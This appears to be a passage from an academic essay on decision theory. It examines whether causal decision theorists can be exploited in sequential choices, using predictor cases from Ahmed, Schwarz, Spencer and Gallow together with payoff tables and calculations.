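### The button and the bet

Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* sets out an example from Ahmed in which an agent, here called Clara, follows causal decision theory. A reliable predictor has already predicted whether she will press a button. If he predicted that she would, pressing costs her $1. If he predicted that she wouldn't, pressing earns her $1. Before she learns what he predicted, she can also bet that he was right. The bet pays $0.50 if he was and costs $1.50 if he wasn't.

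| What Clara does | He expected her to press | He expected her not to press |
|---|---|---|
| Presses and bets | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Presses and doesn't bet | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Doesn't press, but bets | −1.50 | 0.50 |
| Does neither | 0 | 0 |

Clara reasons backwards from the bet. It is worth taking if her credence that the predictor was right is above 0.75, and hers will be well above that whatever she does with the button. So she knows she will bet, and pressing will then cost her $0.50 for certain. If c is her credence that he expected her to press, not pressing is worth

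0.5(1 − c) − 1.5c = 0.5 − 2c,

which is worse than −0.5 if c is above 0.5. In that case she presses, bets and loses $0.50, when she could have left both alone and lost nothing. Someone who accepts bets that together lose money whatever happens has fallen for a "Dutch book". Ahmed calls this a diachronic one, because the two choices come at different times.

When Clara decides whether to press the button, she holds c fixed, because pressing can't change the prediction. When she decides whether to bet, she reasons that since she pressed, the predictor probably expected her to. An evidential decision theorist would treat pressing as evidence about the prediction at both stages. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, not pressing and then betting is worth 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.4 to the evidential decision theorist, who therefore doesn't press.

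### Choices that depend on what one expects to choose

Clara loses money only if c stays above 0.5 while she makes up her mind, and Schwarz replies that it needn't. Her credence about the prediction depends on her credence about what she will do. If x is her credence that she will press, then

c = 0.95x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.05 + 0.9x,

which is above 0.5 exactly when x is. So she should press if she thinks she probably will, and shouldn't if she thinks she probably won't. Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, call this Decision Dependence: in some cases, what a person subjectively ought to do at a given time depends on what she believes she will do at that time. Procrastinate's follow-through probability is a credence about a later choice, but x is about the choice Clara is making now, which is the kind of credence Levi and Spohn reject. Fusco, in *Absolution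 of a Causal Decision Theorist*, argues that Decision Dependence follows from causal decision theory's own formula together with a standard rule for revising credences, and uses it to defend the theory against a different objection, about agents in a deterministic world.

In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow calls a decision between two options self-reinforcing if whichever option one chose would then look better than the other, and self-undermining if it would then look worse. Without the bet, Clara's decision would be self-undermining, because pressing would be worth 1 − 2c, which is positive only if she expects not to press. The bet makes her decision self-reinforcing.

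A choice is stable for Clara if it still looks best to her once she is confident that she will make it. Pressing and not pressing are both stable, but pressing is worth −0.50 and not pressing is worth 0.50. Schwarz favours a version of causal decision theory on which she should make the best stable choice, so she doesn't press. She can press and lose only under a permissive version that allows any stable choice.

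Schwarz ranks the stable choices by how well Clara can expect to do given that she makes each one. Evidential decision theorists rank all options that way, but Schwarz uses the evidence only to decide between choices that have already passed a causal test, so he concedes only part of Ahmed's point.

Schwarz also doubts that pressing is stable. It looks stable because Clara assumes that if she didn't press, she would still bet and lose $1.50. But suppose she is sure that the predictor expected her to press, and then, to her surprise, she doesn't. She might conclude that he foresaw this after all, or that he made a mistake. If she concluded that he made a mistake, she would refuse the bet and end up with $0, which is better than −$0.50. Schwarz doesn't think it is obvious which she would conclude.

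### Two rooms

Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* presents a case in which no option is stable, so looking for a stable choice doesn't help. Clara can take box A, box B, or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has distributed $100 between the boxes. If he expected her to take one box, he put all the money in the other, and if he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each. Because the boxes contain $100 in total, the expected utilities of taking A and taking B add up to 100 whatever her credences are, so at least one is 50 or more. Causal decision theory therefore never recommends the envelope, although people who take a box usually find it empty.

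Suppose that Clara can either collect $35 in Room 1 or go into Room 2 and face this choice. She knows that in Room 2 she would take a box, and that the Frustrater has almost certainly predicted which one, so going in is worth close to nothing. She would stay out even if the Frustrater were less reliable. Say her credence is 0.4 that A holds the whole $100, 0.4 that B does and 0.2 that each holds $50, and that when only one box is full she has a 0.2 chance of picking it. Going in is then worth 0.8 × 0.2 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 = $26, so she takes the $35, although she could have guaranteed herself $40 in Room 2.

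Spencer objects that this breaks the Guaranteed Principle. A decision guarantees a sum if the agent knows that some particular option in it would yield that sum, and forces a sum if she knows that every option in it would. The principle holds that a rational agent strictly prefers a decision that guarantees a sum to one that forces a smaller sum. The argument for it is that a rational agent is never worse off for having more options. A room with only the envelope would be better than Room 1, and Room 2 is that room with two boxes added.

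Spencer restricts the principle to agents who are perfectly rational and know it. Others may have good reason to avoid options they would misuse, as Procrastinate does when she declines. Spencer even agrees that Clara is right to choose Room 1, given what she would do in Room 2. Her mistake is being disposed to take a box. Clara is therefore hedging, like Procrastinate, but Procrastinate regards neglecting the paper as a failing, whereas taking a box would be rational by Clara's own theory.

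*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a similar case. A seller offers Clara two boxes at $1 each, and she may buy one or neither. He has put $3 in each box that he predicted she wouldn't buy. Since he can't have predicted that she would buy both, she must think at least one box has a 50% chance or better of containing $3, which makes it worth at least $1.50 to her. But if his predictions are right three times out of four, the box she buys contains $3 only a quarter of the time, and she loses $0.25 on average. If she expects to buy a box, she should therefore pay $0.20 beforehand to avoid the offer, even though she could keep all her money by refusing to pay and then buying nothing.

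Schwarz answers in *More troublesome sequential choices* that no purchase is stable, so Clara should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, she can expect a profit and has no reason to pay. The same reply would work in Room 2, where an unforeseeable pick between the boxes would be worth $50. The reply fails if the predictor can foresee even how indecision will end. In that case, Schwarz thinks refusing to buy is intuitively better than buying, though this is hard to derive from causal decision theory.

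### Valuing later acts like present ones

In Spencer's case, Clara uses two standards to value taking a box. Inside Room 2, she values it at 50 or more because she ignores what her choice indicates about the contents. From outside, she takes that evidence into account and values the prospect at almost nothing.

A causal decision theorist can remove this discrepancy by valuing later acts in the same way as present ones. Clara would then use her present credences to calculate the value of taking each box, and weight each value by how likely she is to take that box. Since she would take a box that looks worth at least 50, going in is worth at least 50, so she prefers Room 2 to the $35. She now satisfies the Guaranteed Principle, but she opens an empty box in Room 2, whereas she had $35 when she broke the principle.

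There are also cases where the principle fails despite this repair. Suppose that Room 2 contains the $40 envelope and a single box, which holds $100 if a predictor who is right 90% of the time expected Clara to go in, and nothing otherwise. Once inside, she would have credence 0.9 that the box was full, so she would take it. If x is her credence beforehand that she will go in, her credence that the box is full is 0.1 + 0.8x, and going in is worth 10 + 80x dollars. If x is below about 0.31, this is less than the $35 that Room 1 is worth, so she prefers Room 1, and her preference grows stronger as she becomes surer that she will choose it.

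The extra option makes Room 2 less attractive to her. She thinks the box is probably empty, and expects that going in would persuade her that it was full. Under Schwarz's version of the theory, she should go in, because that choice is also stable and is worth 90. A causal decision theorist who allows any stable choice has to reject the claim that more options never make a rational agent worse off.

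### Three boxes and a $60 swap

Decision Dependence gave Clara a way to avoid Ahmed's bet. Gallow describes a case in which it can't help her, because her credences about her present choice make no difference. Clara takes one of three boxes, and the dollar amount in each depends on which box a predictor expected her to end up with.

| He expected her to end up with | In A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
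| A | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| B | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | −100 | 0 |

The predictor is right 80% of the time and makes each of the two possible mistakes 10% of the time. After choosing a box, the chooser may pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C or C for A. Suppose she has taken A, and let a be her credence that she will keep it. By Gallow's calculation, A is worth 70a − 70 and B is worth 70a. B is worth 70 more whatever a is, so she pays the $60 to swap. The same reasoning applies if she starts with B or C. The box she ends up with is worth nothing on average, so she loses $60 on average, though she could have taken the same box at the start and kept it.

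She would also pay $60 just to change the order in which someone offers her the boxes. Given a choice between two boxes, she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. If the first offer is A, with a choice between B and C if she refuses, she takes A because she knows she would otherwise choose C. If the first offer is B, with a choice between A and C if she refuses, she takes B because she knows she would otherwise choose A. B looks better to her than A by 70, so she pays for the second arrangement, although under the first she could have refused A and taken B for free.

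Causal decision theorists usually explain why they end up with less money in Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor gave other people more. Gallow thinks they can't say that here, since someone who refused to swap would be $60 better off with exactly the same boxes in front of her. Gallow instead calls the loss an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons. Just as fishermen who each act rationally can ruin a fishery, a person who can't bind her later self can lose money through a series of rational choices.

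Schwarz doubts that Clara's case is like a tragedy of the commons. A tragedy of the commons needs people with conflicting aims, but Clara wants the largest total payoff at both stages. Schwarz thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is accurate, people who will keep their first box find $0 in it, and people who will swap find a debt of $100 in theirs.

A shared aim doesn't prevent conflict, though, because a person's evidence changes between stages. Spencer illustrates this by adapting another of Ahmed's cases. Clara may take an opaque box alone or take it with an extra $10. The box holds $50 if a reliable predictor expected her to take it alone, and a debt of $50 if he expected her to take both. She must then bet either that he was right, winning $25 or losing $75, or that he was wrong, winning $75 or losing $25. Each cell below gives two values for a pair of choices.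 The first uses her credences at the start, when she thinks the box equally likely to hold either amount. The second uses her credences after her first choice, when she is 90% sure that he predicted it correctly.

| | Bets that he was right | Bets that he was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | −25, then 55 | 25, then 25 |
| Takes both | −15, then −15 | 35, then −45 |

At the start, taking both boxes looks $10 better however she will later bet. Afterwards, betting that the predictor was right looks better whatever she took. So she takes both boxes, bets that he was right, and loses $15 for certain. Taking one box and betting that he was wrong would have earned her $25 for certain. Her earlier and later selves are in a prisoner's dilemma, though both care only about money. Spencer thinks that both choices are rational, and so doesn't regard a certain loss as proof of irrationality.

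Schwarz also points out that, in the three-box case, Clara would favour swapping even before she took her first box, so her earlier and later selves agree about the swap. But if she could choose a box and decide whether to swap in a single act, she would never plan to swap, because taking the next box directly would get her the same contents for $60 less. This supports Gallow's view that she loses because she can't settle both steps together.

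### Plans worth choosing and plans one can carry out

Ahmed has another argument, based on the rule that nobody should choose an act that she knows will leave her worse off than some identifiable alternative. Causal decision theorists accept this rule and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because of it. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Ahmed holds that whatever supports the rule for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, and that choosing by causal reasoning violates it for sequences.

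Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* uses a variant of Ahmed's case called Newcomb Insurance With A Coin. An opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected Clara to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The transparent box is empty. She can take only the opaque box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. The predictor always foresees her choice but can't foresee the coin, so if she tosses it, he is equally likely to have predicted either result. She then bets on whether he correctly predicted how many boxes she took, on the same terms as before. The fourth column below gives the value of each plan once she is sure she will follow it, and the fifth gives the value to her then of the best other plan.

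| Plan | He predicted one box | He predicted both | Worth if chosen | Best other plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet he was right | 125 | −75 | 125 | 175 |
| One box, bet he was wrong | 75 | 75 | 75 | 175 |
| Both boxes, bet he was right | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet he was wrong | 175 | −25 | −25 | 75 |
| Coin, bet he was right | 75 | −25 | 25 | 75 |
| Coin, bet he was wrong | 125 | 25 | 75 | 75 |

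The only plan she can rationally choose is to toss the coin and bet that he was wrong, because no other plan still looks as good as the alternatives once she has chosen it. If she chooses one step at a time, however, she can take one box instead. She would then be sure that he had foreseen it and would bet that he was right. Knowing this, she expects $125 from taking one box, and thinks that taking both would have got her only $25. Taking one box is the best of her stable first steps, so she takes it on Schwarz's version of the theory.

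Her choices break the rule for sequences, because taking both boxes and betting that he was wrong would have paid $50 more whatever he had predicted. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* again replies that she controls only one act at a time. Here she even gains from the mismatch between plan and conduct, getting $125 instead of $75. Someone who could choose the whole plan at once couldn't rationally choose to take one box, and so couldn't count on finding it full.

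Schwarz distinguishes the claim that this case refutes from others that sound much like it.

| Claim | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| If a plan is rational to choose, each step is rational to take | Not if she must make the best stable choice. If any stable choice will do, it holds except in odd cases |
| If a plan has the greatest expected utility, so does each step when she reaches it | No. A plan may look best only because she expects not to follow it |
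| If a plan is rational to choose, the rest of it is still rational to choose after the early steps | Yes if any stable choice will do, but not if she must make the best one |
| If a plan is best supposing that she will follow it, each step is best on the same supposition | Yes, given two further assumptions |

An example with two buttons shows how the rest of a plan can stop being rational after the first step. At the outset, pressing both in turn is the only stable plan, and it pays $10. Pressing only the first would pay $12, but that plan isn't stable at the outset, because someone who expected to follow it would see that pressing neither would pay $15. Once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer choose to press neither, so stopping there becomes stable and is better than pressing the second.

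Schwarz needs two assumptions to prove the last claim in the table, even though it sounds like a truism. One is that, for each step she could take now, Clara is certain what she would choose later. The other is that if she is certain that she will take one step and then another, she is certain that she would take the later one if she took the earlier one. Suppose a plan is best, but some other first step is better than the one it begins with. If Clara is certain what she would do after that other step, taking it amounts to following one particular plan. That plan would have to be better than the best plan, which is impossible.

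Schwarz calls it implausible to assume in general that agents are certain what they would later choose. Even a perfectly rational agent may not know which of two equally good options she would pick. For other agents, the assumption is almost always false, since it requires every probability of following through to be 0 or 1.

A first step can be worth more than every plan that begins with it. In an example from Schwarz's *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*, Clara can go through a left door to get $7 or a right door to choose between a black box and a white box. A psychologist who knows which box she would pick has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other. Clara has no idea which she would pick, so going right and taking the black box is worth $5 to her, as is going right and taking the white one. The best plan is therefore to go left. But going right, considered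 by itself, is worth $10, because whichever box she picked would be the full one. Spencer's Room 2 is the reverse. Going in and taking a given box looks worth about $50, but going in, considered by itself, is worth almost nothing.

Being unsure whether one will follow through doesn't by itself make a first step worth more or less than all the plans it begins. If Procrastinate has a 0.25 probability of following through, agreeing is worth −5 to her, which is between the values of the two plans it could lead to, 10 and −10. The first step's value can fall outside the range of its plans' values only if what she would choose later is correlated with something already settled that affects how that choice turns out.

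### Evidential decision theorists lose money too

Gallow, drawing on work by Ian Wells, gives an example in which evidential decision theory does badly. A contestant must take box L or box M and give the contents to an orphan, Oliver. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has predicted her choice. If he expected her to take L, L holds $100 and M holds $110. If he expected her to take M, L holds nothing and M holds $10. The expected payoff is $90 given that she takes L and $20 given that she takes M, so by evidential decision theory she should take L.

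Oliver can see into the boxes and offers to tell her what is in them. If she knew the contents, she would take M whatever they were. But she now values taking M at only $20 and refusing to listen at $90, so she would rather not hear. Even if the organisers fine Oliver $60 for her refusal, refusing is still worth 90 − 60 = $30 to her, which is more than $20. She therefore refuses, and Oliver ends up $70 poorer than if she had listened, whatever the boxes contain.

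Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes another sequence of choices in which evidential decision theorists predictably do worse than causal ones, and thinks that for almost any two theories one can find cases that favour either. Rothfus (2018), in *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice*, used an example of Skyrms's to argue that evidential decision theorists are hardly more consistent over time than causal ones. A 2024 paper with the same title extends the charge of inconsistency to every decision theory that satisfies a pair of attractive postulates, given the assumptions about evidence that support the charge. Anyone responding to it must therefore give up one of the postulates, give up one of the assumptions about evidence, or deny that the charge matters.

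All the cases with predictors depend on the assumption that a person's act can be evidence about something already settled. Some philosophers deny this for a person who is still deliberating. One argument is that, while she deliberates, asking what she will do is the same as asking what she should do, and her record gives her no reason to act as before. Ahmed replies, as Schwarz reports it, that "I will" can express either a prediction or an intention, and that her record is relevant to the prediction. This resembles Hieronymi's distinction between two questions. Ahmed's reply seems right, since it would be strange for Clara to ignore a predictor's 95% success rate just because she hadn't yet made up her mind.

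A theory could instead require people to keep to a well-chosen plan, as defenders of resolute choice do. Gallow points out that both causal and evidential decision theorists can accept this requirement. Either kind of theorist avoids these losses by accepting it, but not otherwise.

### Whether the loss comes from a lack of control

Under Spencer's broad definition, a person suffers diachronic exploitation if she takes a sequence of options that ensures less than another sequence open to her would have ensured. By this definition, Procrastinate suffers it whenever she declines, because agreeing and writing the review would have ensured 10 and declining ensures 0. Nora suffers it when she stays at home. If they have judged their later selves correctly, neither makes a mistake today. A certain loss therefore doesn't show that the choice leading to it was irrational.

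We can find the source of a loss by asking what the agent would do if she could decide every step at once. Procrastinate would commit to writing the review and get 10. Clara would take one of Gallow's boxes and keep it, which would save her $60. Both lose because they cannot control a later choice.

In Spencer's case, more control would make Clara poorer. If she could settle both steps, she would commit herself to entering Room 2 and taking a box, since that looks worth at least $50 to her, and the box would probably be empty. She gets her $35 only because she can't commit herself and so has to predict what she would do. She also can't blame a conflict between her earlier and later selves, because if she thinks each box equally likely to hold the $100, both selves value everything she could do in Room 2 at $40 or more.

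A causal decision theorist's loss in Spencer's case therefore comes from how she would choose in Room 2, and that choice would be just as questionable if Room 1 didn't exist. She has to defend taking a box there as she defends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but her defence is weaker. The envelope contains $40 whatever the predictor predicted, so she can't say that he gave more to people who choose differently.
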